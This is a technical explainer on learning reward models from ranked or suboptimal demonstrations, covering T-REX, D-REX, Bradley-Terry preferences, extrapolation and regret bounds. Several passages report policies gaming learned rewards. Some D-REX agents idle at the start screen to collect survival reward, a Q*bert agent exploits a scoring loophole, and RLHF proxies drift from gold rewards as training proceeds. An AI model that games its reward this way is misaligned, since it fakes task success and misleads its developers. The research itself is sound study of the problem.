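# Optimising a reward model learned from suboptimal data

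## Learned rewards and two kinds of extrapolation

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use examples or judgements of behaviour to infer what people want, then express it as a numerical score. An optimiser then searches for behaviour that scores highly. The approach suits tasks that people can judge more easily than they can specify or perform. For example, most people can tell whether a simulated robot has done a good backflip, but few could write a formula for a good backflip. Developers of large language models use the approach under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

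The trajectories or responses that people judge are often suboptimal, meaning that they all fall well short of the best achievable result. A system that learns a score from such data and then maximises it sometimes far outperforms everything in the data, and sometimes settles on behaviour that scores highly but that people would reject. In both cases, the optimiser first leaves the behaviour in the data for behaviour with a higher learned score.

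### Trajectories, policies and rewards

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step an agent observes a state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, such as one game or one walk across a room. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Every step earns a reward, and the discounted return of a trajectory adds these rewards up while giving later ones less weight:

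return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, three steps with a reward of 1 each have a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Both the policy and the environment can be random, so the measure of a policy is its expected return, the average return over the trajectories it produces.

Text generation can be described in the same way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of one) as the action. Only the reward is missing, and it has to come from data. Many methods simplify further by treating the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action, so the return is just the score of that response (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

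The true reward is the quantity people want maximised, and the learner never observes it directly. The proxy reward, or reward model, is a learned substitute that the optimiser maximises instead. To measure the gap between the two, experimenters often use a large fixed model, called the gold reward model, in place of the true reward. For example, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trains proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its judgements.

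### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Preference data record which of two pieces of behaviour a judge liked better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to choose. The researchers trained a neural network to assign a reward to every step, so that the total rewards for two clips predicted which one a contractor chose.

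The link between totals and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R(A) is the sum of the rewards in A, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

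The prediction depends only on the difference R(A) − R(B). Preference data therefore cannot reveal whether 100 has been added to the score of every response to a prompt, but this does no harm because the same response still scores highest. Other ambiguities matter more. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what stays undetermined even with unlimited comparisons. Judges who never err reveal only the order of returns, while judges who err exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts also reveal how far apart two options are, through the frequency of their errors.

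Those distances matter wherever outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three outcomes rank from worst to best, and the agent can have the middle one for certain or toss a coin between the other two. If the rewards are 0, 2 and 3, the coin toss averages 1.5, so the middle outcome is better. If they are 0, 2 and 5, the toss averages 2.5 and is better, although the ranking is the same. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives small environments in which a reward fits an exhaustive set of noiseless preferences perfectly and still has the wrong optimal policy. Noise can supply the missing information, but only if human error has the assumed form. Christiano and colleagues already had to modify the plain formula by assuming a 10% chance that a judge answers at random.

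### Why copying stops near the demonstrator's level

Behaviour cloning, a simpler use of behavioural data, trains a policy to give high probability to the actions a demonstrator took in each state. The objective doesn't distinguish the demonstrator's good actions from the bad ones, so a perfect copy performs exactly as well as the demonstrator. An imperfect copy usually does worse, because one mistake can lead to a state the demonstrator never visited, where another mistake is more likely. Sun and van der Schaar cite a bound on the expected number of mistakes that grows with the square of the trajectory's length.

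Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, does not automatically escape this limit. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, trace the problem to the usual aim of finding a reward under which the demonstrations look nearly optimal. If the demonstrator performed badly, such a reward favours the same bad performance. Their own method, T-REX, instead seeks a reward that accounts for a ranking of the demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal, but it cannot account for the ranking. A feature that does, such as distance covered, can keep increasing beyond its value in the best demonstration.

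A model trained by imitation can outperform everyone it imitates when the data come from many people. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model to imitate chess transcripts and found that it sometimes played better than every player in its data. It did so when sampled at low temperature, which means nearly always choosing the most probable output. This works like a vote among the players, because their correct moves coincide more often than their independent errors. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, reproduced the effect with simulated experts who each knew 20% of a set of invented facts. A model trained on data from 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. They also identify two other ways a model can outperform individual experts: drawing on different specialists for different topics, and combining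 facts that no single expert knew together.

So the cap applies most strongly to a single demonstrator, or to a group whose members share the same faults. If everyone in the data gets a move wrong, a vote cannot correct it, but a learned reward could still favour the right move if it scores that move accurately.

### Extrapolation in return

Extrapolation in return means achieving a higher total true reward than any trajectory in the data. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, distinguish this from the weaker result of beating the demonstrations' average. Extrapolation in return need not involve going far outside the data.

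Suppose two drivers follow the same two-leg route, and both pass through the same town halfway. Driver A scores 9 on the first leg and 2 on the second, while Driver B scores 3 and then 8, so each trip totals 11. A trip that combines A's first leg with B's second scores 9 + 8 = 17, which is higher than either driver's total, and both of its legs were in the data.

Reinforcement-learning researchers call this trajectory stitching. Methods that estimate the value of states can stitch by working backwards. The best known continuation from the halfway town is worth 8, so A's first leg is worth 9 + 8 = 17 and B's is worth 3 + 8 = 11. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with methods that imitate whole recorded sequences, which may not produce the combination reliably if no single trajectory contains it. Stitching can make very poor data useful. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*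 (2025), a scheduling system that learned from random solutions did better than the individual solutions in its log. The random data was broad and also contained useful alternatives close to good schedules, so breadth alone did not explain the result.

The calculation assumed that the score of each leg was known. Rankings of whole trips do not directly reveal it. The two trips tie at 11, and a quite different proxy produces the same tie:

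| | First leg | Second leg | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A, true reward | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Driver B, true reward | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Driver A, rival proxy | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Driver B, rival proxy | 8 | 3 | 11 |

Under the rival proxy, the best plan is B's first leg followed by A's second, with a predicted total of 17. Its true total is 3 + 2 = 5, the worst possible. Data from a third driver who had made this trip would expose the error, so a poor trajectory can help the learner more than another average one. If the trip ranks below the other two, A's first leg must be better than B's and B's second leg must be better than A's, which gives the correct plan.

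Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, construct a similar failure in a network of six states. One link has a learned reward of 3 but a true reward of 2. This one overestimate makes a stitched path look better than a recorded path that is actually the best available from the same start. They consider such errors common when rewards learned from a small set of preferences are applied to a much larger set of trajectories.

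### Extrapolation in inputs

The other kind is extrapolation in inputs, which means relying on the proxy's score for states, actions or responses unlike those in the data.

Suppose a judge watches a robot run at speeds 1, 2 and 3 and ranks faster above slower. The reward r = v, where v is the speed, fits this ranking. So does r = v − v²/8, which gives about 0.88, 1.5 and 1.88 at those speeds. The ranking therefore doesn't determine which reward is right, but the two differ greatly at higher speeds. At v = 10, the first is 10 and the second is −2.5. A robot optimising the first reward runs as fast as its motors allow, while one optimising the second stops accelerating at v = 4.

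More comparisons at the same three speeds would help only a little. With Bradley-Terry noise, a judge should prefer speed 3 to speed 2 in 73% of trials under the first reward and 59% under the second, so enough repetitions could separate these two candidates. But r = v − (v − 1)(v − 2)(v − 3)/40 equals v at speeds 1, 2 and 3 and is −2.6 at speed 10, so no number of comparisons among the observed speeds can distinguish it from r = v. A neural network's prediction at speed 10 therefore depends on its architecture and training, and the accuracy of that prediction also depends on how smoothly the true reward continues.

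Language models show the same weakness. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, collected the responses that a model produced while it trained against a proxy. They called a response unsupported if it contained a token that, according to a model of the proxy's training data, would never follow the text before it. They paired each response with the initial model's answer to the same prompt and used a gold reward model to judge which was better. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses and 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew during training. More of the same data may not fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard RLHF can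 miss the optimal policy even with unlimited training data, because the comparisons cover only the starting policy's replies.

The two kinds of extrapolation can occur separately. The 17-point trip earns a higher return than any demonstration but uses only familiar legs. A robot that tries speed 10 and falls over has reached inputs outside the data without improving its return. If r = v is the true reward, running at speed 10 does both. Beating every demonstration therefore does not by itself show that the proxy is reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

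### Two ways of maximising the proxy

How far an optimiser strays depends on its starting policy, called the reference policy, which usually also produced the data. For a language model, this is typically the version already trained on written demonstrations. Suppose that for some prompt it gives response X or Y with probability 50% each, and that the proxy scores X at 1 and Y at 0.

KL divergence measures how far a new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An unchanged policy has a divergence of 0. If the reference policy answers X with probability 0.5, a policy that always answers X has a divergence of log(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats.

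Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself over many rounds. In each round, the policy produces responses or trajectories, the proxy scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. With language models, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score, equal to the KL divergence times a coefficient τ. The ideal solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*). With τ = 1, the probability of X rises from 50% to 73%, at a divergence of 0.11 nats. A smaller τ lets the policy move further.

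Best-of-N draws N responses from the reference policy, which it leaves unchanged, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With N = 4, the result is Y only if all four draws are Y, which happens one time in 16, so X appears with probability 94%. The divergence is 0.46 nats. Researchers long used the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.64 here. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound, and that it is close when the N draws rarely include the same response twice. Even at N = 1,000, the divergence stays below 6 nats.

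Best-of-N can return only what the reference policy produces within N attempts, whereas reinforcement learning can make rare behaviour routine. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that reinforcement learning tends to change the reward less for a given KL divergence. It also charts how either optimiser can reach overoptimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

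Both methods favour whatever the proxy scores highest. On the two-leg route, that could be the trip worth 17 or the trip worth 5, and the proxy would predict 17 in either case. Which properties of the data, the model and the optimiser make the proxy's maximum trustworthy?

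## Learning a reward from ranked poor trajectories

Video games have a built-in score, so researchers can directly test what happens when a policy maximises a proxy. They hide the score, fit a proxy to poor play, train a policy to maximise the proxy, and then evaluate the policy using the hidden score as the true reward. In 2019 Brown and colleagues ran this test with T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation). The new policy scored more than twice as much as the best playthrough in the data in four of eight Atari games, but scored zero in another.

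### How T-REX works

T-REX takes a small set of trajectories and their order from worst to best. It needs neither their scores nor the demonstrator's actions, only the sequence of observations. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick two trajectories at random and cut a segment of the same length from each.
2. Pass every observation in both segments through a neural network that outputs a reward, and add up the rewards in each segment.
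3. Turn the two totals into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and adjust the network so that the segment from the higher-ranked trajectory becomes more likely to win.
4. After thousands of such pairs, fix the network and train a policy by reinforcement learning to maximise its output.

Step 3 reduces a quantity known as the cross-entropy loss. If A comes from the lower-ranked trajectory and B from the higher-ranked one, then

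loss = −log P(B preferred to A).

Totals of 2 for A and 3 for B give B a probability of 73%, for a loss of 0.31. Swapping the totals lowers that probability to 27% and raises the loss to 1.31.

The loss shows why a ranking excludes rewards that merely justify the demonstrator's behaviour. The all-zero reward gives both segments a total of 0, so its loss is log 2, or 0.69, on every pair. Any constant reward has the same loss, because the segments have equal length. A reward that gives the higher-ranked segment a larger total on average achieves a lower loss, at least at a small enough scale. If a demonstrator usually runs at speed 2 and occasionally at 1 or 3, a reward that peaks at speed 2 justifies the usual behaviour but contradicts a ranking that puts speed 3 first.

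Twelve trajectories form only 66 pairs, but cutting them into segments gives many more, and for most Atari games the researchers drew 6,000 pairs of segments, each 50 to 100 observations long. Some of the labels are wrong, because a lucky stretch of a bad game can be better than a dull stretch of a good one. Comparing the opening of a good game with the end of a bad one would be especially misleading, so for Atari, T-REX requires the segment from the better game to start no earlier than the segment from the worse one. This rule also pushes the learned reward to rise as a game goes on, which suits games where the player makes steady progress. In the racing game Enduro, training on short segments produced a policy that scored no points, so the researchers compared whole games with most of the frames removed. In every game they also blanked out the score and the number of lives so that the network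 could not use them.

Sun and van der Schaar class T-REX and RLHF together as preference-based reinforcement learning. But Christiano and colleagues kept collecting judgements while the policy trained, which can correct the proxy as the policy reaches new situations. T-REX collects every judgement beforehand, so its proxy has to stay accurate in those situations without further correction. To reduce the amount of ranking needed, *TROFI* (2025) uses the same loss to fit a reward to a ranked subset of recorded trajectories, then labels every state in the full dataset with that reward.

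### Scores with correct and incorrect rankings

For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues trained a policy on the true score, saved copies of it at intervals, and recorded 12 full games played by these early versions. In the main experiment, they ranked the recordings by true score. In a second experiment, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to watch pairs of recordings and choose the better performance.

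| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, correct ranking | Human labels correct | T-REX, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

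With correct rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. Each T-REX figure is the average score over 30 plays from the best of three training runs, which used different random seeds. The researchers picked the best run by its true score, which someone who has only the proxy cannot do, so a typical run may do worse than the table suggests.

The robot experiments instead averaged results over five training runs. They used three simulated robots whose task was to move forward as fast as possible, and the reward included a small hand-written penalty for effort. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, covered a distance of 12.5 in the best of its nine worst demonstrations and 46.9 after T-REX. With better demonstrations, the distance rose from 89.9 to 143.4, while a policy trained on the true reward reached 199.1. The one-legged Hopper went from 3.7 to 15.1, close to the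 15.9 it reached when trained on the true reward. The four-legged Ant did badly, covering 7.3 after T-REX when its best demonstration had covered 54.6.

In HalfCheetah, T-REX learned from the ranking that faster was better, but its policy still resembled the behaviour in the demonstrations. When trained on the worst demonstrations, in which the robot crawled, it produced a faster crawl. It reached a near-optimal gait only when the demonstrations already included attempts to run upright.

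In Hero, the player has to find a way through a maze, blow up walls, rescue people and destroy enemies. When T-REX learned from human novices' demonstrations, it did worse than the best novice in similar games. It scored 0 to the novice's 2,600 in Montezuma's Revenge, and 551 to 1,360 in Ms Pacman. In Video Pinball, however, it scored 20,000, while the best human score was 4,210. One plausible reason is that a short segment of play can show progress in pinball, but not whether a detour through a maze was worthwhile.

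Moderate errors in the ranking did little damage. Brown and colleagues started from a correct ranking of Hopper trajectories and repeatedly swapped neighbours. Performance dropped little until about 15% of all pairs were in the wrong order. These swaps are a mild form of error because they mostly confuse trajectories of similar quality.

The researchers collected six human judgements per pair, took the majority and dropped ties, but the labels were still only 63% to 88% accurate in seven games and 59% accurate in Enduro. With these labels, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Label accuracy alone did not determine whether it did so. T-REX succeeded in Beam Rider with 63% accuracy but failed in Hero with 78%, and a perfect ranking did not help there either.

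For the robots, the researchers also ranked the demonstrations without a judge, ordering them by when the learning agent had produced them on the assumption that later attempts were better. With the worst demonstrations ranked this way, HalfCheetah covered a distance of 51.4, slightly more than with the correct ranking.

### Predicted against true return

A policy's final score depends on both the learned reward and the reinforcement learning. To examine the learned reward alone, Brown and colleagues plotted its predicted return against the true return, including for trajectories far better than any demonstration. If predicted return keeps rising with true return beyond the best demonstration, the learned reward extrapolates to better play than it was trained on.

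They did so in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the observation with the highest predicted reward had no aliens left and all the protective barriers intact. No demonstrator had destroyed all the aliens, so the reward model had successfully extrapolated to an observation outside the demonstrations.

The relationship was weaker in the other three games. In Pong, the proxy gave higher rewards to long games without a clear win or loss. This mistake is understandable because every demonstration was a defeat. A player who loses 21–0 loses quickly, so a longer game usually means better play among losing players, although it usually means worse play among winning ones.

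In Q\*bert, the proxy predicted returns poorly, yet the policy scored 40 times as high as the best demonstration. It had learned to earn points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. Because the proxy was poor, the behaviour it favoured seems to have earned points partly by luck, so a high final score is weak evidence that the proxy was accurate.

Good plots are not conclusive evidence either. In the follow-up paper by Brown and colleagues, the better trajectories came from agents trained for longer on the true reward, so they show how the proxy scores competent play. An agent optimising the proxy seeks the highest proxy score, which may lie in states that no competent player visits.

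### D-REX: ranking by added noise

The follow-up paper also introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which generates the ranking automatically. It first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator by behaviour cloning. It then runs this copy at several noise levels ε, where ε is the probability of replacing each action with a random one. D-REX ranks trajectories with less noise above those with more, then uses T-REX to learn a reward from the ranking. For Atari, it used 10 demonstrations to produce 100 ranked games, 20 at each of five noise levels. For the robots, it started from a single demonstration.

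The idea is that noise destroys whatever the demonstrator was achieving. Forward movement is probably desirable if it becomes rarer as noise increases. A feature that is equally common at every noise level is probably irrelevant.

A simple calculation supports the ranking. Suppose the copy picks the best action with probability β, and there are so many possible actions that a random one is almost never the best. Over T steps, the expected number of suboptimal actions is

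T × (1 − β(1 − ε)).

With T = 1,000 and β = 0.6, this gives 400 suboptimal actions without noise, 700 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1. The calculation assumes β is the same in every state and ignores that one mistake can lead to another. In the experiments, average returns fell almost steadily as noise increased.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three training runs. Its return in HalfCheetah was 973, 418% above the best demonstration's 188. In Hopper it reached 2,072, 77% above the best demonstration's 1,168, although generative adversarial imitation learning, an established imitation method, reached 2,700. D-REX fell short only in Pong, where it scored −9.5 against a best demonstration of 14. In Q\*bert it scored 22,544 against 850 because the policy exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points.

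To check whether D-REX had learned more than the value of survival, Brown and colleagues trained another policy with a reward of 1 for every time step, which only encourages making the game last. This policy also beat the best demonstration in Q\*bert (where it scored 17,074), Beam Rider and Breakout. D-REX scored higher in all three, but these results are weak evidence that it had learned more than to survive. Enduro and Seaquest provide better evidence because a player can prolong both games by doing nothing. The survival policy scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, while D-REX scored 248 and 801.

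The learned reward had a similar weakness at first. It often gave a small positive reward just for staying alive, and some policies sat at the start screen to collect it indefinitely instead of playing. The researchers fixed this case of reward hacking by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them last. The fix worked because they knew that inaction was bad in these games, but inaction could be the best choice in a task where most actions are dangerous.

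D-REX keeps T-REX's loss and changes only the source of the ranking. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) therefore uses T-REX as its only baseline among methods that try to outperform the demonstrator.

*SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) tested D-REX on a longer, adversarial task, a simulated game of capture-the-flag between two teams of two boats. The returns D-REX predicted matched the true returns poorly. During a game, its learned reward fluctuated, with no clear change when either team captured a flag.

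They trace part of the problem to short segments. A segment of attacking and a segment of defending belong to different parts of the task, so little can be learned from comparing them. The rule about starting times causes another problem, because a team can fall further behind as a game goes on. Suppose the cloned policy loses 2–0 with moderate noise and 5–0 with heavy noise. D-REX may compare the end of the first game, when the team is 2–0 down, with the start of the second, when the score is 0–0, and label the first segment as better.

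SPLASH compares whole games, sampled every 40 time steps, and discards any pair whose noise ranking contradicts the result. It also requires the final state of a won game to have a higher reward than the starting state, and the final state of a lost game to have a lower one. Its predictions followed the true return much more closely than those of D-REX, including in games better than the training data. But the comparison is uneven, because SPLASH uses the actual score to filter its data. Crowley and colleagues do not report training a policy on either reward, so their results don't show what happens when a policy maximises it.

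### What a ranking can identify

Brown and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer rankings to demonstrations. Suppose an agent can choose between three outcomes with true rewards of 10, 9 and −100. An expert always chooses the first. Learned rewards of 1, 0 and 0 would explain that choice, but an agent optimising them would be indifferent between the second and third outcomes if the first were unavailable. A ranking of all three outcomes rules out those learned rewards.

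The point generalises to rewards that are a weighted sum of features. Each comparison between two trajectories rules out every set of weights that would reverse it, which removes everything on one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible weights. A complete ranking of all policies narrows the possible weights at least as much as knowing only the optimal policy. This is because a complete ranking includes every comparison with the optimal policy, whereas suboptimal data include none.

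A further result concerns how fast the region shrinks. If each random comparison removes about half of the remaining wrong rewards, then removing x% of them takes

k = log₂ (1 / (1 − x/100))

comparisons. Seven are enough to remove 99%, and ten to remove 99.9%.

Real data fall short of this for two reasons. The 66 comparisons among 12 ranked trajectories are not independent, because the 11 comparisons between neighbours imply all the others. They also cover only poor trajectories, rather than random pairs from all possible trajectories. For example, the ranking of the robot at speeds 1, 2 and 3 was also consistent with r = v − v²/8, which makes the robot stop accelerating at speed 4, and ranking the same speeds again would not exclude that reward. The volume of the remaining region therefore matters less than whether it still contains a reward with a bad maximum. Brown and colleagues also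 prove that a small enough reward error guarantees improvement over the demonstrator, but a ranking of poor trajectories does not by itself ensure that the error is small.

Even when the true reward fits every comparison, training may select a different reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three actions whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. One demonstrator always takes the first action, two almost always take the second, and one always takes the third. The data contain three comparisons, in which each of the first three demonstrators is correctly ranked above the last.

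Suppose the two middle demonstrators take the first action 1% of the time, and the learned rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1. The true reward then gives the recorded comparisons a combined probability of 0.18. A reward of 1 for the second action and 0 for the other two gives them a probability of 0.27, so its T-REX loss is lower, and the resulting policy always takes the second action, which is wrong. The second action gets the higher reward because it appears on the winning side of two comparisons, while the first action appears there in only one.

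The example works only because nobody compared the best demonstrator with the two middle ones. Adding those two comparisons makes the true reward the best fit again. T-REX with a complete ranking would include both comparisons, but large preference datasets usually cover only a small fraction of the possible pairs.

Kim and colleagues propose replacing rankings with a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum. They keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit. A demonstrator who is good at only one part of a task still helps, because the limits combine across demonstrators.

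The test used a grid world with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. It measured how far the truly optimal policy's return fell short of the best possible return when both were calculated with the learned reward. The average shortfall fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a standard method that fits one reward to all the demonstrators' choices, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

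In a second test, a small language model learned from five demonstrators, who each knew one tool, to score sequences of arithmetic tool calls. It scored the correct sequence higher than one with a single wrong tool in 75% of cases, up from 64% with one demonstrator. As with SPLASH, this tests the scores, not a policy that maximises them. The method also needs someone to specify the demonstrators' limits, which are often unknown.

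### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Rankings and limits both add information that the demonstrations lack. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that some added information of this kind is necessary. It describes a person by a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. A perfectly rational planner picks the best policy for the reward, while a human planner has biases and makes mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy.

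For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. Watching more games does not show which is true, even if the observer can predict every move.

Regret is how far a policy's return falls short of the best achievable return, and it can be large here. Whatever policy an agent adopts on the person's behalf, some reward that fits the evidence gives that policy at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy.

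A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any pair that explains the behaviour contains a description of the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But three useless explanations are almost as simple as the policy:

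- The person has a reward of zero everywhere, and a planner that produces the observed policy regardless.
- The person earns a reward of 1 for each action they actually take, and chooses perfectly.
- The person loses 1 for each action they actually take, and always chooses the worst option.

Reversing both the planner and the reward of a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. These results assume a programming language that can express such operations briefly, because an artificial language could make any chosen explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the useless ones, arguing that it has to specify the strength of every human bias.

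T-REX avoids the problem by assuming that the person ranking the trajectories usually ranks better ones higher. D-REX assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance and that noise makes performance worse. Each method's assumptions exclude the zero reward and the reversed reward.

The second useless explanation is harder for D-REX to exclude. A reward of 1 for each action that matches the cloned policy would give trajectories with less noise a higher total reward, as the ranking requires, but maximising it would only reproduce the clone. D-REX cannot represent this reward exactly because it scores observations and not actions, but a reward for reaching situations that the clone often reaches could fit the ranking almost as well. When D-REX does outperform the demonstrator, it is partly because the network tends to learn features, such as distance, that can keep increasing.

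*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses differences between demonstrators instead of a ranking. It assumes that every demonstrator's behaviour mixes the same optimal policy with the same suboptimal one, in unknown proportions. The method alternates between estimating each demonstrator's proportion and estimating how likely each action is to be optimal. It then trains a policy to maximise a score based on that likelihood. The method keeps updating the score with the policy's own behaviour, whereas T-REX and D-REX leave the reward fixed.

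In simulated control tasks where only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's data came from the optimal policy, the method performed about as well as methods trained on the optimal part alone. Because the data contained some optimal actions, the method had to find them rather than improve on them. The demonstrations alone did not determine which of the two policies was the good one, since swapping the labels explains the data equally well, so an expert had to judge at least one action.

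## When a small reward error guarantees a good policy

A learned reward is never exactly right, so any guarantee for the policy that maximises it has to allow for error. The simplest guarantee assumes the error is small in every state. Training makes the error small only on average over the data, and a guarantee based on that average weakens as the new policy moves away from the data.

### A small error in every state

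In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues prove a guarantee of the simple kind. Let π* be the best possible policy and π̂ the policy that the optimiser finds. Write J for a policy's true expected return and Ĵ for the return that the proxy predicts. The amount by which π̂ falls short of π* is the sum of three gaps:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The first gap is the amount by which the proxy underrates the best policy, and the last is the amount by which it overrates the policy found. If the proxy is wrong by at most e in every state, neither gap can exceed e + γe + γ²e + …, which adds up to e/(1 − γ). The middle gap is zero or negative when π̂ exactly maximises the proxy, because no other policy then has a higher predicted return. An exact maximiser therefore loses at most

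2e / (1 − γ).

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so the maximum return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An error of 0.01 per state then reduces the return by at most 2, and an error of 0.1 reduces it by at most 20. An error of 0.5 could reduce it by the full 100, because a proxy that gives every state a reward of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, yet it gives good and bad policies the same return.

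The limit cannot be lowered in general. Suppose one policy earns 0.51 at every step and another earns 0.49, while the proxy gives both 0.50. An optimiser may pick either, and picking the second loses 0.02 × 100 = 2 over 100 steps, which equals the limit for an error of 0.01.

Brown and colleagues' Theorem 1 turns this into a condition for beating the demonstrations' average return. It also allows for an optimiser that has not fully maximised the proxy. The theorem assumes that the proxy is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The middle gap is then no larger than the biggest difference between π* and π̂ in the discounted total of any single feature. The new policy is certain to beat the demonstrations if

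J(π*) − J(demonstrations) > biggest feature difference + 2e/(1 − γ).

The feature term is often larger than necessary, since two policies can visit different states and still have the same predicted return. If the optimiser comes within d of the proxy's maximum, d can replace the feature term, and the proxy no longer has to be a weighted sum.

For example, suppose the best possible return is 95, the demonstrations average 60, and the error is 0.1 per state. An exact maximiser then scores at least 95 − 20 = 75, which beats the demonstrations. If the demonstrations average 80, the same bound doesn't guarantee an improvement. The condition is therefore easier to meet with a worse demonstrator if the error stays the same. But the error is usually larger with poor demonstrations, because they rarely include the states that a good policy visits. T-REX's HalfCheetah, for instance, ran much farther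 after learning from better demonstrations.

The largest error can also overstate how much a policy could lose. Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to every reward, and in a task that never ends, that constant does not affect which policy is best. If a proxy is 0.3 too high in every state, its largest error is 0.3 and the limit on the loss is 60, but the policy that maximises the proxy loses nothing. An intermediate step in the proof avoids this problem by using the difference between the highest and lowest error, which is zero here.

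But when rewards are rare, even a tiny error can ruin the policy. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 for a win that takes 100 steps, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the win is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. Suppose also that the proxy is correct except that it gives 0.01 per step for idling. It then values endless idling at 0.01 × 100 = 1, so a policy that maximises it never plays. Some D-REX policies failed in a similar way, by sitting at the start screen. In this game, the guarantee ensures a better result than idling only if the error is below about 0.0018.

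### Why training does not control the largest error

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) notes that research on robust decision-making has also studied proxies that stay within a fixed distance of the true reward for every state and action. Fitting a reward to comparisons does not produce such a proxy. The training loss averages over the recorded comparisons, so a state that never appears in them does not affect it. In the speed example, the cubic reward that agreed with r = v at speeds 1, 2 and 3 has the same loss as r = v on any comparisons among those speeds, however much the two differ at speed 10.

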